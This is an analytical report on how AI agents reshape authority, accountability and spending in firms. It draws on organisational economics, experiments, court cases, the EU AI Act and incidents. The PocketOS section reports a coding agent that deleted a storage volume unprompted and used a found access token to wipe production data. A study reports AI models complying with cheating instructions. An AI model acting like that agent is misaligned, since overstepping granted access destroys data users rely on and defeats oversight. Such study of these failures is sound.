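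Suppose the invoice desk looks each week for the best use of spare cash, such as paying some suppliers early in return for a discount. The best option is worth $1,000, and the one the subordinate (a clerk or an AI agent) prefers is worth $700 on average. A clerk always investigates if the manager never overrules them, but their effort falls in proportion as the manager gets more involved. An AI agent always investigates, however involved the manager is.

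| Share of weeks in which the manager investigates (invented figures) | Expected gain with a clerk | Expected gain with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $700 | $700 |
| 30% | $643 | $790 |
| 60% | $712 | $880 |

Interfering a little with a clerk is worse than not interfering at all. When the subordinate is an agent, each extra investigation adds to the gain, so the manager only has to decide whether it is worth the time.

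### A subordinate without a career

The difference arises because an agent has no pay or promotion at stake and doesn't search less carefully after the manager overrules it. Another of Aghion and Tirole's reasons to delegate is that staff value deciding some matters, such as how they dress, and will accept lower pay or less say elsewhere in return. This reason doesn't apply to an agent either, because it doesn't ask for such concessions.

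Rubber-stamping remains a problem, however, because it depends on who has the information, not on anyone's ambition. An agent that has processed every payment record will usually have more information than the manager. The model also predicts that superiors investigate urgent decisions less, which makes rubber-stamping more likely. A conflict of interests can remain too, because an agent's written goal may leave out something the company wants. The manager cannot predict the resulting bias by considering what the agent stands to gain.

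*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement in which the AI leads, breaking up the task and calling on a person for judgement, private information or authorisation. In a trial with 32 people, results were better than when people led and called on the AI. Tang and colleagues say that treating people as "tools" in this way does not reduce their authority. That is true of formal authority, since the person still has to authorise certain choices, but the system decides when to consult them and what to present, which gives it much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

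A manager can keep some real authority by choosing which decisions to make or review. Aghion and Tirole suggest that superiors keep the decisions they know well from experience. They also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can reverse the decision later, though the cost of reversing it is worthwhile only when a lot is at stake. At the invoice desk, agents could schedule small payments alone while the manager examined a few large ones before seeing any recommendation.

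It is harder to tell whether this has worked, because counting how often the manager overrules the agents can mislead. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates stop proposing what they expect a superior to reject, and an agent that learns from past approvals could do the same. Fewer reversals might then mean that the manager has taught the agent what the company wants, or that the manager has stopped checking.

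### Orders that people accept

In *The Functions of the Executive*, Barnard argued that the people who receive an order accept it as authoritative only if they understand it, can carry it out, and believe it fits both the organisation's purpose and their own interests. They rarely check these conditions, because most orders fall within a "zone of indifference", where people comply without asking why. The zone is wider when the rewards of the job clearly exceed its burdens.

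A clerk will match invoices in whatever sequence the manager likes, but might question an instruction to ignore a supplier's complaint and would probably refuse to forge a delivery record. Simon used the term "area of acceptance" for roughly the range of orders an employee will follow.

An AI agent also carries out some instructions and declines others, but the boundary depends on its training and settings. Neither a pay rise nor bad treatment by a manager changes which instructions it accepts. Barnard's account therefore explains little about why agents obey, but it is more useful for explaining what happens when people receive orders from software.

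### Four questions about a late payment

Acceptance is only part of legitimacy. In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general belief that an organisation's actions are right or fitting by its society's standards. People may believe this because the organisation serves their interests, because they approve of it morally, or because they cannot imagine an alternative. Suchman also noted that an organisation can depart far from accepted norms and remain legitimate if nobody notices.

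Suchman wrote about whole organisations. For a single decision, such as having the invoice desk pay the small workshop after 60 days, it helps to separate four questions.

| Question | The delay may be legitimate if | It may not be if |
|---|---|---|
| Was it lawful? | The contract allows 60 days | The contract says 30 |
| Was the person who made it entitled to? | The manager set the rule within limits agreed with the finance director | An engineer changed an agent's settings during a test |
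| Was the procedure fair? | The same rule covers similar suppliers, and the workshop can ask a person to review its case | Nobody can tell the workshop why it has to wait |
| Was the purpose proper? | The company needs the cash for wages | The manager wants a better figure before bonus day |

An AI agent can make a procedure fairer by applying a rule more consistently than eight clerks would and keeping a record of each case. But it can apply an improper rule just as consistently, and its accuracy doesn't establish that anyone had the right to set the rule.

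### Assistant, arbiter and manager

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports three arrangements of authority, found in interviews with 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance or management.

In healthcare, the AI assisted doctors by flagging possible problems in scans or suggesting diagnoses. The doctors made the decisions and were accountable for them. They wanted to know when the system was likely to be unreliable so that they could check its output against their own judgement.

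In finance, the AI was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain its decisions to customers. One banker said customers ask "me", not the system, why they were refused. Two branch managers described refusals of customers who had gone bankrupt after medical or natural disasters. The managers thought these decisions overlooked the circumstances, but they had little means of correcting them. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability–authority asymmetry, in which workers answer for decisions that the system has largely made.

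In the third arrangement, the AI was a manager that assigned shifts or made recommendations staff were expected to follow. A recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed with a recommendation had to justify the disagreement to the team. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority comes from being better informed. Here the recruiter may know more about a candidate than the system does, but the system still gains real authority because recruiters have to explain themselves only when they disagree with it.

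Workers did not always obey a system that had formal backing. At a multinational chain, someone visited to check that the crew followed the scheduling system. One crew member said they followed it for a while after each visit, then did what they wanted. In Barnard's terms, some of the system's orders lay outside the crew's zone of indifference, the range of orders they would accept without question. A supply chain analyst at another workplace complained that people who ignored the system there disrupted everyone else's work. The crew may have had no way of seeing whether they caused similar disruption.

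The three arrangements may partly reflect the three industries, since each arrangement appeared mainly in one of them. The interviews also describe older systems, since they came from sessions whose other findings Lee and colleagues published in 2024. Someone who supervises a current agent could hold several of these positions in one day.

### Do workers think AI managers are fair?

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) make a more controlled comparison in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*. They randomly assigned 382 players of the video game Minecraft to a human manager, an AI manager, or a human manager who received an AI's recommendations. Each player had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, the manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced and paid them 0, 20 or 50 cents. Of the two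 AI managers, one applied rules about how quickly players progressed, and the other had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos.

| Manager | Rated advanced | Average pay per attempt | Perceived fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29¢ | – |
| Human with AI recommendations | 31% | 26¢ | No clear difference |
| AI applying rules | 1% | 18¢ | No clear difference |
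| AI trained on video ratings | 1% | 11¢ | Both lower |

Players under the rule-based AI earned about 40 per cent less than those under a human, but found their treatment about as fair. Under human managers, players' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether their rating matched their own view of their skill. It depended on this much less under the AI. Dong and colleagues think people take a machine's judgement less personally, and they warn of "silent exploitation" because resentment normally helps restrain employers.

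The ratings also suggest a milder reading, that some players may have accepted lower pay because it matched what they thought they deserved. Human managers rated 46 per cent of players advanced, though only 31 per cent had described themselves that way. The rule-based AI rated 88 per cent intermediate, which was also the most common self-assessment, and there was no clear evidence that it rated players below their own estimate more often than human managers did. The experiment was also short, and players could not talk to each other, so nobody could find out that a colleague with a human manager was earning more.

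Other studies find that reactions depend on what the manager is doing. *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in which employees thought AI fairer and more accurate than the average human manager at structured, data-based evaluations. HKUST (2025) reports studies in which people saw the same message as less benevolent when it came from an AI, and strongly preferred a human manager when they were in distress. Appearance can matter too. Trinity College Dublin describes an experiment in which people reacted more negatively to being denied a bonus when the AI manager was presented as female, although the decision was identical.

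These studies measure whether people accept a decision, which is evidence about only some of the four questions. The players who accepted 18 cents could not know how the other managers paid. An employer that relied on their answers would learn that its pay system caused no complaints, but not whether it was fair.

### Staff who can refuse

Acceptance also limits what the people at the top can do. Aghion and Tirole note that employees need protection from orders they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river. Such protection helps outsiders as well, because a company cannot easily cover up a scandal if its staff won't take part. Several writers argue that this check will weaken as agents replace staff. Their argument has four premises:

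- Leaders need other people's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce.
- Some of those people will refuse, delay or report an improper order.
- Their resistance makes a difference, because the leader cannot simply give the job to someone else.
- Agents will take over the work, and will be more likely to comply.

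The second premise is easily overstated, since most participants in the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience experiments gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when told to. But an organisation may need only one person to object. If each of eight clerks independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting an improper order, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one will. Eight agents built on the same model are likely to respond alike, so the chance could stay close to 10 per cent. This uniformity would help if the model reliably refused improper orders, because the manager couldn't find a more compliant agent among them.

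Some experimental evidence supports the fourth premise. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people write instructions for reporting die rolls, where higher numbers earned more money. When the instructions asked for full cheating, three AI models complied 98 per cent of the time and a fourth 79 per cent. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though this lost them money. The most effective remedy was to end the instructions by explicitly forbidding false reports, but this usually did not stop all the cheating.

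The compliance rates are a poor guide to how a current agent would respond to an order to falsify a company's accounts. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by the standards of late 2026, and the cheating was worth only a few cents a roll.

Köbis and colleagues also found that people were less honest when they gave orders than when they did the task themselves. This problem may matter more for people who move upstream. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated by setting a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, only about 15 per cent chose full honesty. The dial let them ask for cheating without describing it. When participants wrote instructions instead, about a quarter asked for cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for people and for machines.

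### Agents that refuse

If AI agents replace staff who can refuse orders, developers could build the ability to refuse into the agents. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents in high-stakes settings should be loyal to whoever instructs them, but only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their principal. Human employees similarly have no duty under the law of agency to carry out unlawful instructions.

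To make this possible, the law would treat an agent as a "legal actor" that has duties but not necessarily rights. *Law-Following AI* makes its strongest case for government, where officials are often immune from lawsuits and fear of personal punishment is one of the remaining restraints, because an agent has no such fear. A government might have to demonstrate that an agent follows the law before putting it in a sensitive post.

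Many of the objections to the proposal appear in O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Legislators write many laws assuming that officials will enforce them selectively, and people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. An agent at the invoice desk that always refused to pay late might stop the company from getting through a bad week, even if its suppliers would have tolerated the delay. The original proposal weakens this objection by letting agents take some legal risks and giving priority to basic criminal and constitutional law, but somebody then has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

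Agents might also refuse unevenly. An agent that had learned to associate violence with men could refuse a man's request and grant the same request from a woman. Some workshop participants feared that giving agents duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Others thought an agent could not fairly be judged without some procedural rights. On that last point, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies Spain's entities without legal personality as a precedent in existing law.

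An order can be lawful and still be wrong. A clerk may refuse such an order on grounds of conscience, but an AI agent that follows only the law would carry it out. A leader who controlled the legislature could also change the law to permit an order before giving it.

Anthropic's instructions for its own models go beyond requiring that orders be legal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. According to the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the constitution tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it.

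A writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, asks where a company gets the authority to give its product a constitution. Tech Policy Press notes that the constitution does not explicitly mention human rights, although a 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An elected government might reasonably object to a private company deciding which government orders are legitimate, while people who fear abuse of power might just as reasonably object to a government being able to stop an AI from refusing any order.

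The two positions conflicted in 2026. On 4 March, the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance (University of Oxford, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional in August.

AI companies may see too little of how governments use their models to act as a check. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often forbid companies to retain any data. An agent built to refuse illegitimate orders can do so without the company monitoring it, but this works only if the government cannot train the refusal away or switch to a more obedient model.

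### Who may sit on a board

The law still reserves formal authority at the top of a company for people. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person (a human being). Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. The others may be companies, but not AI systems, which are not legal persons.

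Since 18 November 2025, new company directors in Britain have had to verify their identity with Companies House, the official register. Existing directors were given a one-year transition period, which ran into November 2026. Parliament passed a law in 2015 that would require all directors to be human, with some exceptions, but governments had not brought it into force ten years later.

Such rules matter because the law controls companies largely through the people who run them. For example, *Law-Following AI* notes that directors breach their duty of good faith if they deliberately cause their company to break the law. A company run only by software would have no person bound by that duty.

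The rules do not determine who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole observed that executives can dominate a board and often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A human board that adopts an AI system's recommendation at every meeting still meets the requirement for human directors, though it may breach other duties.

The law gives other kinds of company more freedom. Members of an American limited liability company, for example, can largely write their own rules for running it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that, under some states' laws, the members could bind the company to follow an algorithm's decisions and then withdraw, leaving no person in charge. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this.

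## Who answers when an agent makes a mistake?

The law requires people on company boards partly so that someone can answer for what a company does. It gives less guidance about who inside the company should answer when an AI agent pays the wrong supplier or deletes a file. Managers often have to decide for themselves whose mistake it was. One experiment suggests that some managers take less responsibility and catch fewer errors when they believe the work came from an "AI employee".

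### An employee called ALEX-3

For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 31 per cent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their company listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

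Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, either job descriptions or budgets. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used. They told another group that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager. They told the third group that the author was Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same in all three groups.

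The label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes across the full sample, but it did have an effect among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts.

| Outcome | All managers: change when "AI tool" becomes "AI employee" | Companies with agents on the chart: "AI tool" | Companies with agents on the chart: "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|
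| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | −0.004 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Planted errors caught | −0.4 points | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | +2.6 points | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | −1.7 points | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3.2 points | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score, which also penalises false alarms, fell by about 16 per cent in these companies, and requests for further review rose by 44 per cent. Managers who believed a human employee had written the drafts showed no comparable fall in accuracy, so the effect doesn't seem to come from supervising subordinates in general.

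The subgroup was small. If it made up 23 per cent of the 813 managers, it had about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. The difference between its shift in blame and that of other managers was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. The researchers also could not randomise which companies put agents on their charts, and those that did tended to be larger and were more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues found that none of company size, industry or managers' use of AI produced the same pattern, but these companies may differ in other ways.

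The increase in requests for review may also be less harmful than it looks. The experiment paid managers for requesting a further review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught more. Many managers caught so few errors that requesting a review was the right choice. In companies with agents on the organisation chart, the "AI employee" label made managers' requests match their performance about 17 percentage points more often. Wiles is more critical in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, describing managers as "kicking it down the road". An extra reviewer can help only if that person doesn't also assume that somebody else is responsible.

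Popular accounts often omit that the average effect across the full sample was close to zero. O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) reports that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when an "AI employee" had supposedly done the work, but leaves out the average effect. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the same figure, and a summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who include the study's own researchers, also omits the average effect. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* does report it.

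The table's figures come from a March 2026 draft. HCAMag describes a version published in July, which again found a fall of about 16 per cent in the subgroup and little effect on most managers. The draft dates the fieldwork to January 2025, but this looks like an error, because the trial registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), scheduled the experiment for 9 to 16 January 2026.

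### Too little blame and too much

Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who seems responsible for an error and who can be held accountable for it. An employer can discipline, retrain or dismiss a person, but these measures can't hold software accountable. One manager told the researchers, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass reports that staff at another company, which named its agent Kevin, ask why Kevin made a mistake.

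Blaming the agent is sometimes reasonable. If an agent misreads a clear invoice, the software caused the error, and the manager may have had no say in choosing it. Managers in the experiment were asked whom they held accountable, but some may have answered by naming what caused the error. But if the inquiry ends with Kevin, nobody has to explain why the company gave Kevin that task or why no check caught the error.

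The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard such cases can be to judge. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for failing to guard against its drivers becoming complacent, and found that its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing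 outside a marked crossing. The driver was at fault, and so was Uber, which had given one person the job of watching for rare failures.

A manager can face both problems with the same agent. Before anyone notices an error, the manager may check less because the work seems to belong to the agent. Once the error is found, the company may blame the manager because the manager's name is on the approval.

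### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database, the live data its customers relied on. Two accounts describe what happened, one by PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and one from its cloud provider, Railway, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give the following sequence:

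1. Crane created an access token, a kind of password for software, to add and remove web domains at Railway. The token opened everything in the account.
2. PocketOS left the token in a file on a computer where the agent could read it.
3. On 24 April the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
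4. The agent searched for a token, found Crane's, and used it to send Railway a delete command.
5. Railway's programming interface carried out the command at once. The same deletion through Railway's website would have left 48 hours to undo it.
6. The volume held the live data. Its backups also seemed to have gone, and PocketOS had to restore a copy that was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental businesses to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

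The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway did not warn how much the token could do, and that its tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but conceded that its website did not make clear which to choose. These accounts are partly compatible, because a token limited to one project may still allow deletions inside that project. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, and Tom's Hardware read Railway's response as accepting some of the blame.

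Crane also blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not stop the agent. He said less about PocketOS's own part, which was to leave the token where the agent could find it and rely on its cloud provider for recent backups. He did advise the provider's other customers not to keep their only copy there.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible account whether or not it is accurate. It also didn't settle who was accountable, since the agent could not compensate the rental businesses or lose its job.

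If a junior developer had started that session, they would have been an obvious person to blame, despite having no part in deciding what the token could do or how Railway handled deletions. The people with the most control over the outcome had made their decisions earlier. Crane created the token, PocketOS decided where to keep it, Cursor set limits on its agent, and Railway decided that one command could delete a volume immediately.

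### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts have been unreceptive to the idea that software can be responsible for its own mistakes. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the website, the airline did not give these reductions after travel, and Air Canada refused the claim.

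In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It found that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, including both fixed pages and the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

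The tribunal deals with small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Later rulings in other countries mostly point the same way, though they concern different areas of law:

- A regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service liable in February 2024 after its automated system wrongly reported that a company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The service had chosen to use the software, so it could not disown the result.
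- In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a company selling software to screen job applicants could face a discrimination claim as an agent of the employers who used it. In May 2025 the court let an age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a large group of applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.
- In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025 after ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. Its reasons included ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the fact that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

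The Workday case raises the possibility that a supplier will have to answer alongside the company that uses its software. The ChatGPT case shows that a warning can help the supplier, although it was a defamation case and the false statement had misled nobody. An airline customer who relies on a wrong answer about fares has a stronger claim than the plaintiff in that case.

These cases decide whether a company is liable to someone outside it. The tribunal did not ask who at Air Canada had approved the chatbot, tested it or ignored complaints about it. A company that loses such a case can still discipline the employee nearest to the error, so clear liability for companies does not prevent moral crumple zones inside them.

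### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further by regulating how companies arrange human oversight before anything goes wrong. These oversight duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, managing workers and judging creditworthiness. They would not normally cover an agent that only matches invoices, but they probably would if the agent also rated clerks' performance or assigned their tasks based on their behaviour.

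Article 14 deals mainly with the design of the system. The company that provides the system must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot signs of malfunction, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

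Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system works, suspend its use if it poses a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system in the workplace. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.)

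Under the Act, most of these duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

A separate directive on product liability treats software as a product and can make its manufacturer pay for harm caused by defects. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It would not help a European company in PocketOS's position, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes.

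### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, because they don't reliably recognise an algorithm's mistakes or correct them well. He concludes that requiring oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable without making it safe, and can let both the agency that uses the system and the company that supplies it shift responsibility to the person overseeing it.

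The experiments on missed errors, including those with trained reviewers, give the first step considerable support. The second step is political and harder to test, since it depends on whether a legislature or company that could not point to a human overseer would have rejected the system.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public or its representatives should then review that case before the agency goes ahead. If the evidence shows that oversight does not work, the agency should not rely on it as a safeguard, but Green does not conclude that governments should remove people and let algorithms decide.

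Defenders of the AI Act can reply that, besides human oversight, it requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and meet accuracy standards. An employer that gives oversight to someone without training or authority breaks Article 26, so the Act offers some protection against making that person take the blame for the system's mistakes. People also do more than catch errors. When a bank's system refuses a customer a loan after a medical bankruptcy, the customer needs someone who can hear the circumstances and change the decision, even if that person would miss most of the system's mistakes.

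This reply works if regulators ask for proof that oversight is effective. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and a company could appoint a trained person, install a stop button and still have a reviewer who approves almost everything. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds would be a better test than reading the reviewer's job description. Johann Laux likewise argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the people who oversee AI need oversight themselves. Green's evidence comes mostly from algorithms that advise officials on single cases. When an agent takes thousands of actions, a person has even less time to consider each one, so Green's demand for evidence is more pressing for agents.

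### When is it fair to hold someone accountable?

Holding a person accountable for an agent's work is fair only if they could have influenced it. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that effective overseers need the power to affect the system and its results, access to the relevant facts, control over their own behaviour, and suitable intentions. An organisation can meet many of these needs by giving overseers information, time and the power to stop the agent. It also needs to name the person who is accountable for the agent's work.

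The information has to cover what the agent can access as well as what it has done. Crane could have read every line the agent wrote in the test environment without learning that it could delete live data. The invoice desk manager would need a list of the systems the agents can enter, the largest payment they can prepare, and a record of finished matches.

The company can reasonably expect only what the manager has time to do. If the manager has ten hours a week for review and each invoice takes three minutes, they can read 200 of the 2,000. It would be unfair to blame them for one wrong match among the 1,800 nobody read. The manager can fairly answer for how they chose the 200 and how they responded to any problems in that sample. The finance director should answer for allowing only ten hours.

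The power to stop an agent is of little use if the agent finishes before anyone can act. Nobody could have read, understood and halted the PocketOS deletion in nine seconds. Railway's 48-hour delay gives people a practical way to stop a deletion because it makes the action reversible, regardless of who is watching. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeats a finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail. For fast and destructive actions, it therefore makes more sense to hold people accountable for the limits they set in advance than for how they react at the time.

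Wiles and colleagues stress the last condition. They recommend giving each agent a human owner, setting minimum standards of review for important decisions, and ensuring that requests for a second opinion don't replace careful checking. Their experiment did not test these remedies, but an older one by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) gives some reason to think they could help. Participants who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than those who did not. Making people accountable for other things, such as how fast they responded, did not reduce these errors. So making an owner answer for how many invoices the agents process may not improve the owner's checking.

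Naming an owner is also the easiest of the four conditions to meet, because it takes only a line on a chart. A company that stops there has created a moral crumple zone, where the named owner takes the blame for mistakes they had little power to prevent. The owner should be able to refuse the role, or restrict the agent, until the company meets the other three conditions.

Even a well-supported owner can control only part of a system that several companies run. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs alone from agents that operate across organisations, where each organisation has less power to prevent a failure. An owner at PocketOS could have deleted the token or moved the backups, but only Railway could change how its interface handled a delete command. Companies that connect their agents to a supplier's systems therefore need to settle in the contract who can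 reverse an action, how quickly, and who pays if it can't be reversed.

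## Who decides how much money, computing and attention agents get?

A finance director who gives the invoice desk a large computing budget for its agents and ten hours a week for review largely determines how much work the agents do and how much of it anyone reads. Companies designed most of their procedures for dividing up money and staff around spending that takes weeks or months to approve, but AI agents can run up costs within minutes. In 2026, several large companies had to work out who should control this spending.

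### How firms divide up money

In *Managing the resource allocation process*, Bower (1970) studied capital budgeting in a large company and found that much of the choice happened below the board. In the textbook account, divisions propose investments, the finance department estimates the returns and the board picks the best. In the company Bower studied, managers close to operations noticed a need, such as a factory short of capacity, and defined a project to meet it. Middle managers then decided which projects to back, and risked their reputations on them. Senior executives had most influence through the targets, rewards and reporting lines that shaped what people proposed. *From Resource Allocation to Strategy* (Bower and Gilbert, 2005) brings together research on whether a company's strategy is a plan made at the top or the sum of many smaller decisions like these.

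Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, gives headquarters a more active part. Headquarters can take money from one project and put it into another, which Stein calls "winner-picking". A bank can refuse a loan, but it cannot move money between its borrowers' projects in this way. Suppose two divisions have $1 million each, and one earns 5 per cent while the other earns 20. If the second can also earn 20 per cent on the extra $1 million, moving the money there raises the firm's return from $250,000 to $400,000 without raising new funds. Stein's model implies that headquarters may sometimes do this better when it oversees a small and focused set of projects.

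Later models give less optimistic results. In Scharfstein and Stein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, division managers pursue their own advantage and headquarters in effect buys them off with larger budgets, so strong divisions subsidise weak ones. Brusco and Panunzi's *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* shows that even perfect winner-picking can weaken incentives, because managers who like having funds to control may work less hard if headquarters can give the money they earn to somebody else.

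### Labour on a meter

Hiring a ninth clerk for the invoice desk would take a budget request, an advertisement and some interviews, and the clerk's salary would then stay much the same each month. An employee can start ten agents in a morning without asking anyone. AI companies increasingly charge for agents by the token, a fragment of text, so the cost depends on how much the agents read and write. Angelo (2026) reports in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* that Anthropic moved from a flat fee to charging by use, and quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI predicting that people will buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water.

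Computing costs can grow very quickly. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer, Steinberger, whose roughly 100 agents used $1.3 million of computing in a month, or about $1,800 an hour if they ran day and night. An optimised set-up would have cost about $300,000, so how someone configures agents can affect the cost more than how many they run.

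### Uber's budget

Uber introduced Claude Code to its engineers in December 2025 and encouraged them to use it, partly with leaderboards that ranked heavy users. By April 2026 the company had spent its AI budget for the whole year. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that he was "back to the drawing board".

Willison (2026) found the overrun unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could know how popular coding agents would become. Falling prices do not make such forecasts easier, because use can grow faster than prices fall. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. But Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cites figures from the consultancy Bain showing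 that the price of a token halved in a year while token use grew by 450 per cent, which together would multiply spending by 2.75. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

Uber responded by capping each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Spending on one tool does not count against the allowance for another. Willison calculates that an engineer using two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, about 11 per cent of the median pay package for Uber's American software engineers.

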